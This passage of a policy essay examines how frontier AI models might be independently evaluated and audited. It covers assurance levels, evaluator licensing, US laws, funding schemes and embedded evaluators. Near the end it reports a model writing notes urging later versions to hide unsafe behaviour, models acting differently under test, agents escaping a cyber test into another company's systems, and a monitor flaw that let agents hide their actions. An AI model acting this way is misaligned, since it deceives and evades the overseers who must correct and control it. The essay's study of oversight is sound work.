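| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | Can it be done? |
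|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with the option of switching off some filters; some internal documents and interviews | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months | Some model internals, records of computing use and safety decisions, and staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | The internals of all models, and any area that worries the auditors | Not yet |
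| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and management to detect active deception | Not yet |

Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe only what evaluators can see and do, whereas these assurance levels also depend on how long the auditors spend and how much they take on trust.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In their view, one of the first AAL-1 audits was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that the company's model might sabotage people's work.

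Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the levels possible today, can find honest mistakes but are less likely to uncover deliberate deception, so they depend partly on the developer's honesty. Audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 would depend on it less but would be hard to carry out without public authority. Unless a law prevented it, a company could agree by contract to let a private auditor look anywhere, then end the contract when the auditor got close to something embarrassing.

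### Licensing evaluators before reliable methods exist

A licence can show that evaluators are competent to use a method, but not that the method works. Kalkar and colleagues think this is a serious problem for licensed private evaluators, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs). As of late 2026, nobody had built institutions to check evaluators' competence or the validity of their methods. A state could designate an AI evaluator that had never passed anything like the proficiency tests that chemical weapons laboratories take.

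Kalkar and colleagues suggest that governments start with what an authority can check now, such as staff expertise and record-keeping, and require validated methods as researchers develop them. Each designation would cover particular kinds of work, so an organisation approved to evaluate AI tutors couldn't automatically evaluate hacking tools. Evaluators would also have to say when no reliable method exists for a question.

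Having the state designate evaluators seems better than leaving the market alone until the science is ready, since companies are already hiring evaluators. The danger is that a developer will advertise its "state-designated evaluator" and leave out the evaluator's caveats.

A market could also reward leniency without anyone being dishonest. Suppose five evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a danger, as in the earlier example about second opinions. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them clears a dangerous model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and a developer that could see all five results could publish only the most favourable.

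Real developers probably wouldn't pay for five full evaluations. But they can learn which evaluators rarely find problems and hire those, so stricter evaluators will get less work. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent this shopping around, though much depends on who pays the evaluators and who assigns them.

### What American laws require

American lawmakers have mostly chosen private evaluation, but they disagree about how much of it to require. The table shows the position as of October 2026.

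| Law or bill | Status | Who approves evaluators? | Must developers use one? | What does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | Government Operations Agency | No | Evaluators' skill at assessing risks from AI systems |
| California AB 1405 | Law | The same agency registers auditors | No | Auditors' registration and conduct |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law | Department of Consumer Protection | No | AI systems, judged against the state's risk standards |
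| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Nobody named | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Compliance with rules on managing catastrophic risks |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | CAISSI, under its old name | Yes, twice a year | Catastrophic risks from frontier models |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Commerce Department | Yes, with stricter rules for the largest developers | Compliance, and whether precautions are good enough |

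**California** started with a more ambitious plan. An early version of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission on AI standards. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the plan for the state to write its own standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the changes.

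The governor signed a more modest law in September. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must develop criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028, but developers don't have to use one. An audit that follows an identified standard can count as evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. An IVO may take money from the company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

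Applicants for designation will propose their own tests and methods, which makes the concern about licensing evaluators too early quite realistic. However, the agency must consider existing standards, consult working groups, update its criteria and develop procedures for suspending or removing IVOs that do poor work.

From 2029, AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to sell or carry out the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't seek a job with a company while auditing it, or retaliate against employees who report misconduct. The state can remove offenders from the register. SB 813 describes covered audits as checks on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a team that only tests whether a model can hack computers may fall outside that description.

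**Illinois** will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publication. But the developer picks the auditor, and the law doesn't name an authority to approve the choice.

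The audit is also narrower than it might sound. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as a check on compliance with the law's framework requirements. A framework is the set of written procedures a developer uses to manage catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor might not test any models, and a company that followed weak procedures could still get a good report, as long as those procedures met the law's requirements.

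Connecticut is running a pilot in which it can select up to five IVOs. According to Kalkar and colleagues, companies volunteer their systems and can use a passing result to support their defence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to take part, but also to prefer an easy test.

**The federal proposals** go further. Under the Great American AI Act draft, evaluators would look for critical safety incidents and developers would have to report the hazards they found. Each violation could cost a developer $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct, and override some state AI laws. If it overrode Illinois's audit rules, private evaluation might become less strict in some ways even as it spread nationwide.

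The draft would have the US centre license evaluators even though the centre tests models itself. Kalkar and colleagues think a body that designates evaluators shouldn't carry out evaluations. A centre that did both might be reluctant to license an organisation that had criticised its work, or to admit that one of its licensees had found something the centre had missed.

The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that in July 2026 the draft's sponsors put one part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (called the FRONTIER AI Act in some sources). The bill would require large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. According to BillTrack50, very large developers would also need licensed IVOs to assess whether the frameworks were good enough to reduce catastrophic risks, which Illinois doesn't require.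 These assessments would happen every six months.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *FRONTIER Act*. Private evaluators would supply evidence, and a public official would decide how to respond.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

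OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law and both California laws, according to MLex. They may sincerely want outside checks, but they also benefit if customers trust their products and other states copy rules they already follow.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable.

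An external auditor of internal controls has a different job from a model evaluator. The auditor might run no tests of its own and instead check that a company runs its planned safety tests and that someone senior reads the results. These checks are useful if the company's tests are good, but they won't reveal a danger that all the tests miss.

AI auditors could report to a committee of the company's directors, as financial auditors do, so that the managers they are checking can't easily hide bad news. The directors would still have a duty to the company, however.

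Because the accord is voluntary, a company could replace an auditor who criticised it, or leave the accord altogether, without breaking the law. Kalkar and colleagues see the accord as an endorsement of self-regulation and worry that it will devalue independent verification. That could happen if customers and legislators treat an auditor chosen under the accord as equivalent to one that a public authority has checked. The accord might also help by getting companies used to auditors before Illinois's requirement begins in 2028.

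### Government laboratories with private staff

The American weapons laboratories show that evaluators can work with secrets without being civil servants. The Energy Department owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one. The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 until 2006, when a consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over.

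The contractor hires and pays the scientists, many of whom have security clearances. The government sets the programme, keeps its own officials at the site, and can replace the contractor or cut its fee. An AI evaluation body with this structure could offer higher salaries than the civil service and still compare a model's answers with classified weapons information.

The government can overrule the weapons laboratories' advice, but it can't change their directors' annual assessments of whether the warheads they are responsible for are safe and reliable. By law, the secretaries of defence and energy must pass these assessments to the president unchanged, though they can add comments. This rule would be easy to copy for AI evaluations.

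The arrangement has kept specialist teams together for decades, but contractors have sometimes managed the laboratories badly. In February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste burst in an underground store in New Mexico because workers at Los Alamos had packed it with an unsuitable type of cat litter. The store closed for almost three years. The government cut the contractor's fee for that year by about 90% and later invited other organisations to compete for the contract.

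A private employer therefore didn't prevent dangerous carelessness, and replacing that employer took years. This structure also wouldn't give AI evaluators much independence from ministers, who would control nearly all of the contractor's income. It would work best for tests that need secret information and highly paid specialists, and if a rule prohibited editing the findings.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

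The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so for decades it has let some company employees approve work on its behalf. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it ran a unit of these employees. They approved designs for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and they reported to Boeing managers.

The FAA could overrule the unit or keep a decision for itself, but to do that well, it had to know which decisions mattered. The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. FAA officials assessing the aircraft didn't fully understand the final version of the software.

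Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure, according to a House committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX crashes. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers, who could overrule Boeing, sided with the company against the FAA's own engineers.

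American authorities grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Congress then passed a law that required the FAA to approve each member of the manufacturers' units that do certification work on its behalf, and banned companies from interfering with those members' work.

Brundage and colleagues blame excessive self-certification and deference to Boeing. That is fair, but delegation can't be the whole explanation, because American flying had become much safer over decades in which the FAA delegated a great deal. More specifically, the FAA had lost track of a dangerous part of the aircraft, and the people who knew most about it had a boss who wanted the aircraft approved.

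An IVO would be more independent than Boeing's unit, because the developer wouldn't employ its staff. But a government that handed all its testing to IVOs could still end up like the FAA. After a few years without testing any models itself, it might have nobody able to tell a careful report from a careless one. Evaluators who work inside AI companies would face some of the same pressures as Boeing's unit, even with an outside employer.

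### An industry that inspects itself

American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The companies pay for it, and it works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) employs some of its evaluators and borrows others from power companies. A team usually visits each plant about every two years and gives it a grade from 1 to 5, which the plant's owner can't overrule. But only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to close, and INPO doesn't publish its reports.

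INPO relies mainly on embarrassment and money. Company heads learn how their plants compare with everyone else's, and the nuclear industry's insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

These pressures don't always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a harsh letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left soon afterwards. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the regulator had acted.

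Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in 1990. INPO probably deserves some credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the two effects are hard to separate. Having two sets of inspectors didn't prevent every serious mistake. Both INPO and the NRC missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

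AI developers have some of the same reasons to inspect one another. Brundage and colleagues point out that one company's accident can damage a whole industry, as Three Mile Island did. They also mention that OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, so rivals can cooperate.

But most nuclear power companies in 1979 had their own local customers and weren't trying to put each other out of business. An AI developer could win customers from a rival that got a bad grade, and it would be nervous about letting the rival's engineers study an unreleased model. An American INPO for AI would also lack a partner like the NRC, unless Congress gave some agency the power to stop a dangerous model, as the FRONTIER Act would.

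### Which work should stay public?

These cases favour a mixture in which private auditors examine companies and a public team keeps testing models itself. The public team, or its contractors with security clearance, would run tests that need classified knowledge. The public team should be separate from the office that licenses private evaluators, for the reason Kalkar and colleagues give.

The public team should also repeat some of the private evaluators' tests. Kalkar and colleagues suggest reviewing a mixture of randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones and those that attract credible complaints. Repeating the tests would cost more than reviewing the paperwork, but it would keep the public team's skills up to date. Even a small random sample would make carelessness risky. If the team repeated one evaluation in ten, a private evaluator that did 20 a year would have an 88% chance of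 being checked at least once that year.

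## Who should pay the evaluators and choose which one tests a model?

A public team that repeats some private evaluations will catch careless work, but it does not remove the main reason for leniency, which is that a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can hire a different one next time.

Suppose each contract is worth £2 million. A lenient evaluator has a 90% chance of renewal after each one, and a strict evaluator has a 60% chance. The lenient evaluator can expect nine more contracts, worth £18 million, and the strict one can expect 1.5, worth £3 million. The numbers are invented, but even a mild preference for leniency in renewal decisions adds up quickly.

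Other industries have had this problem. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts.

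AI evaluators are in a weak position to resist this sort of pressure. Most are small non-profits, and it was still unclear in October 2026 how they would get funding, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Donations have provided some of the money, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable to support a whole field.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

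The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many of its dirtier factories to submit an audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator.

The scheme had good safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

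Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different. Their sample was all 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit, most of them in textiles. They chose 233 at random for a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one during 2009 and 2010. The new arrangement had four parts:

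- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which covered the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

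Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of factories under the old arrangement. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had placed 73% of their readings in a range just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit.

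The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Some false reports remained, since auditors still put 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, in a survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old arrangement also enlarge the average drop. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though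 Duflo and colleagues have good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Only the worst polluters cleaned up, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. When it found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time. For pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

### Which part of the reform worked?

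We can't tell from the trial how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced the parts together and had too few factories to test each one separately. Each part also seems to depend on the others. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checks. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements, a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to skip them.

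The evidence is weaker for two parts of the scheme, the accuracy bonus and the repeat checks. Reported pollution at the treated factories rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped. But every treated factory's auditor became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise. The repeat checks may have helped too. Auditors who had recently been checked also became more accurate at factories outside the scheme, perhaps because they thought checks could happen there as well.

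### Would it work for AI?

The trial is good evidence against letting a company choose and pay its own tester, even a licensed one. Gujarat already had certificates, rotation and penalties when the trial began, and its audits were still mostly useless. A licensing scheme for AI evaluators could fail in the same way if it lets developers choose their evaluators, as Illinois's audit law does.

It is less clear that the whole package would work for AI. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, so a second reading could show that the first was false. An AI evaluator who fails to find a dangerous ability may have been careless, may have missed it by bad luck, or may be right that the model lacks it. Paying evaluators to agree with a second team would be a mistake, because it would reward both teams for running the usual tests and punish a team that found something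 the other had missed. A bonus for finding abilities that an organiser had planted in a model would be fairer.

There are also fewer AI evaluators than there were auditors in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more of them wanted to join than the researchers could use. If only three organisations can test for biological weapons risks, suspending one removes a third of the capacity, so evaluators may not take the threat of suspension very seriously.

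There are also few developers, so an evaluator will keep meeting the same ones however the work is assigned. Random assignment stops a developer from withholding the next contract, but the developer can still offer the evaluator's staff jobs or make access difficult. A state that can cut off a factory's electricity gives the factory's owner a strong reason to act on a bad report. If no one has similar power over AI developers, paying evaluators better might make their reports more honest without making the models any safer.

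Duflo and colleagues caution that their study covered only two years and that the people doing repeat checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors. They also suggest longer assignments in complicated fields where an auditor needs time to get to know a client, and AI is such a field.

### An opt-in clearinghouse

Two American proposals from 2026 would take the choice of evaluator away from developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would work roughly like this:

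1. The clearinghouse accredits private auditing firms that meet minimum standards, and the government oversees them.
2. Developers that opt in pay fees, which finance the auditors and help new firms enter the market.
3. The clearinghouse, acting as a neutral intermediary, assigns an auditor to each audit.

The proposal directly addresses the problem of developers shopping around for an evaluator, at least for those that join. It would also be easier to start than a compulsory scheme, because no company would be forced to pay.

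However, a developer that expects a bad report has the most reason to stay out of the clearinghouse, and one that gets a bad report has a reason to leave. Insurers or government buyers could reduce this problem by requiring clearinghouse audits. The clearinghouse could also make members pay several years in advance, so that leaving after a harsh audit wouldn't save them money.

The Federation of American Scientists chose private auditors partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. The worry is reasonable, but it also applies to a federal clearinghouse, because an administration that couldn't rewrite an audit could still pressure the clearinghouse to accredit friendly firms.

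### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring developers to pay in advance into a common fund for IVOs, the licensed private evaluators. Fees would depend on how much evaluation work a company's models were likely to need and would be scaled to the company's size. A public body would approve the fees and the budget, and independent accountants would audit the fund every year.

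An administrator would run the fund under the body that licenses IVOs, but with its own governance. Neither developers nor IVOs would have a say in running it. The administrator would divide the money into five accounts:

| Account | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | Planned evaluations |
| Protected reserve | Repeating evaluations, retesting after fixes, and responding to incidents |
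| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, proficiency tests, and methods that everyone can use |
| Public reporting | Summaries of findings across many evaluations |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, appeals and financial audits |

The protected reserve is probably the best idea in the proposal. When a result looks doubtful, the developer who liked it and the evaluator who produced it have the most reason to avoid a second test. Under these rules, documented evidence of a problem would release the money for that test, and neither of them could veto it.

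A committee whose members serve fixed terms would choose the evaluator. It would invite IVOs to submit evaluation plans, reject any IVO that lacked the necessary skills, staff or security, and then compare prices only among the rest. If several IVOs qualified, the committee could rotate among them or pick the best bid. The developer could object to a choice because of a documented conflict of interest or a gap in the IVO's qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

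IVOs would get paid as they reached agreed milestones, such as delivering their evidence. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The administrator wouldn't need to see the findings, which would make it harder to reward IVOs for reaching a particular result.

One weakness is that the same organisation would house both the licensing office and the fund. An evaluator that upset it could lose both its licence and its income, so the office and the fund would have to be governed separately in practice. Another weakness is that payment would depend on following an approved plan. Evaluators could change the plan if they documented their reasons, but some would probably stick to it to avoid the paperwork, even when a model behaved strangely.

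### Levies and taxes

A simpler alternative is a levy based on a company's size or spending, paid to a public evaluation body or a fund. If fees depend on the expected work, each extra test raises a developer's bill, so the developer will argue that its new model is a minor update. A levy avoids this because the bill stays the same however many tests the evaluators run.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a rate of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, although they would start with voluntary contributions through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They estimated in 2025 that each of the top companies would owe about $10–50 million a year at this rate. Two companies at the upper end would pay about £75 million between them, more than AISI's yearly budget of about £66 million.

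It may be fairer to base the charge on total spending on computing, whether rented or owned, than on capital spending. With a charge on capital spending, a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company could pay very little while the cloud company pays a lot.

American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992, which sets a precedent for making an industry pay for its own scrutiny. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, after the regulator has negotiated with the industry, and this gives the companies a regular chance to bargain over how reviews work. To avoid this, a levy for AI evaluation should continue until lawmakers repeal it.

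Funding evaluators through taxes avoids payments from developers, but it lets ministers cut the budget of an evaluator who embarrasses them. Kalkar and colleagues also argue that developers should pay because they create the risks and profit from them.

| Arrangement | Who pays? | Can a developer stop paying? | Who picks the evaluator? | Who could apply pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | The developer | Yes | The developer | The developer |
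| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Yes, by leaving | The clearinghouse | The government, and developers that threaten to leave |
| IVO fund | Developers, by law | No | A committee | The licensing body, and whoever approves the fees |
| Levy for a public body | Developers, by law | No | The public body | The government |
| Taxes | Taxpayers | Not applicable | The public body | The government |

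A mixture of tax and levy funding looks safest. Taxes could pay for the public team and its secure facilities, and the levy could pay for private evaluations and repeat tests. A government budget cut could then hurt the public team without bankrupting the private evaluators. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, already combines money from the US government and vehicle makers. Kalkar and colleagues note that the institute uses separate research and review committees to keep funders out of its scientific judgements.

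### Does random assignment waste specialists?

The obvious objection to drawing lots is that evaluators have different expertise. A team skilled at hacking may know nothing about viruses, which would make it a poor choice to test a biology model.

The answer is to draw lots only among qualified evaluators. Gujarat did this. Its auditors were all certified, a separate scheme with specialised auditors covered the most polluting factories, and audit firms with more teams got more factories. For AI, Kalkar and colleagues' committee could use the bids to decide which evaluators are good enough, then choose among them by lot. This would sometimes miss the best bidder, but developers couldn't influence the draw by lobbying.

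Developers shouldn't be able to reject evaluators without giving a reason. If five evaluators are qualified and a developer can reject the two strictest, its chance of getting the most lenient one in a random draw rises from 20% to 33%.

Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, so an assignment could last two or three years, with the next evaluator joining for the final few months. If only one organisation is qualified to test for a particular risk, the evaluator can't be chosen by lot. The fund should then pay a public team to repeat more of that organisation's work, and pay to train a second organisation.

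### Credits and free access

Developers can also support evaluators without giving them money, by offering computing power, free access to their models, or credits for using them. For a small evaluator, this support could be worth more than a contract, and it might be just as reluctant to lose it.

The planned AI Biosecurity Lab in Britain shows how large such support can be. News reports in October 2026 said that OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute up to £200 million. The government's description of the lab, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, breaks down the same total. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide "up to £100 million" in model credits, access and technical support. The government is adding £100 million of its own.

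About two-thirds of the advertised £300 million is help in kind. Credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the lab can't use them to pay salaries or buy a competitor's services. The terms of the credits weren't public when the government announced the lab, according to TVN24's Polish news report *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony*. It therefore isn't clear whether either company could withdraw them after a disagreement.

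The lab's job is to detect biological threats and speed up vaccines and treatments. It isn't an evaluation body, so depending on these companies' models may do it little harm. The same gift would be much more worrying if it went to an organisation that had to report on those models.

Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI are already among the backers of AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Although this support is for research and doesn't pay for tests, AISI should still keep it well away from the people who evaluate those companies' models.

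Evaluators can't practically refuse all help in kind, because they need access to a model to test it. Developers should be required to provide that access, so that evaluators owe them nothing in return. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers of the riskiest models are expected to give external evaluators free access, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) points out.

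Other credits should go to the common fund for a fixed period, with no right to withdraw them early. The fund should publish their value and count them as income. Evaluators should avoid using a developer's credits to grade tests of that developer's models, since the grading model could share the tested model's blind spots.

### Dividing the money among sites

Even when a body pools its funding, its sites can still all depend on one developer. Suppose a levy raises £60 million a year for a body with four sites, and three developers pay £30 million, £18 million and £12 million. If headquarters divides the money evenly, every site gets half its funding from the largest developer. That is tolerable only because the law requires the developer to pay. If contributions were voluntary, the developer could put pressure on all four sites at once by threatening to stop paying.

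How headquarters passes the money on also matters. If each site earned its whole budget from the tests it carried out, a site that did half its testing on one developer's models would lose half its income when that developer refused access. Headquarters could instead divide the £60 million like this:

| Part of the budget | Total | Per site |
|---|---|---|
| Core grants for staff, computers and security, fixed for three years | £36 million | £9 million |
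| Payments for assigned tests | £12 million | £3 million |
| Central reserve for repeat tests and emergencies | £12 million | None in advance |

The same refusal would now cost the site £1.5 million out of £12 million, or 12.5%, and headquarters could give it other work. The exact split between core grants and payments for tests is a matter of judgement. A body whose sites had become lazy might put more into payments for tests, but core grants should cover at least the permanent staff, who would otherwise worry about their jobs every time they wrote a harsh report.

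The reserve also has to protect headquarters if a large developer goes bankrupt or fights the levy in court. If half of the reserve went unspent each year, headquarters would need five years to save the largest developer's £30 million. A government guarantee could cover the gap until then.

Partner laboratories and member institutes are harder to protect, because they have income that headquarters doesn't control. Each should declare everything it receives from developers, including credits at their market price. If one developer provides more than perhaps 5% of a site's income, the site shouldn't test that developer's models. A university should also declare gifts to its other departments, because a president who hopes a developer will fund a new computer science building may try to influence what the evaluators publish.

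Headquarters should also keep paying a site when a developer refuses to work with it after an unwelcome report. Headquarters shouldn't assign a different site until it has investigated the refusal, because an immediate replacement would give the developer back the power to choose its evaluator.

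## Should evaluators work inside the AI companies?

Pooled funding and assignment by lot can stop a developer from choosing its evaluator. They do less to protect the independence of a team that works inside the company, because the team still relies on the developer for computers, entry passes and permission to read documents. But that team may learn more than a team at any other site could. These embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as a developer's staff, had only been promised until autumn 2026, when a handful of agreements were signed.

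### What an embedded evaluator can see

Most outside testers get a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks. OpenAI has invited outside teams to test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, the areas they tested included deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. Testers like these learn how a model responds to their prompts, but they see little of how training produced the behaviour.

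Training records can show behaviour that a finished model hides. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started writing notes telling later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo Research and OpenAI had also found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. An evaluator who can query checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, can look for when such behaviour began.

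Embedded evaluators may also read monitoring records, which show what AI agents do while the company's own staff use or test them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cyber test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outsider reading the same records might have asked about the traffic sooner, but might also have missed its significance, as the engineers did despite knowing the systems better.

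The best evidence that embedding finds real problems comes from a trial at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. METR, a Californian non-profit, and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. An outsider with only the public product could not have examined that system. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the repairs.

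### The September pledges and Accenture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge on 12 September 2026. He wanted every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and assess alignment (whether the models act as their developers intend). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access.

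Six days later, Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promised that evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. It also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

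Accenture has a lot of other business with Anthropic. The two companies agreed in 2025 to deploy AI for clients and to train 30,000 people on Anthropic's Claude models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. In March 2026 Accenture announced a security product that runs on Claude. Earlier that year it had projected that its work with AI partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI would more than double. A harsh report could therefore cost Accenture much more than an evaluation contract.

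Anthropic's deal with Accenture isn't exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to name other evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic was already in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

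### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had signed its own agreements with four organisations, each with a different job.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six researchers for four months, on agreed models and periods |
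| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Monitoring training runs, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and improving alignment |
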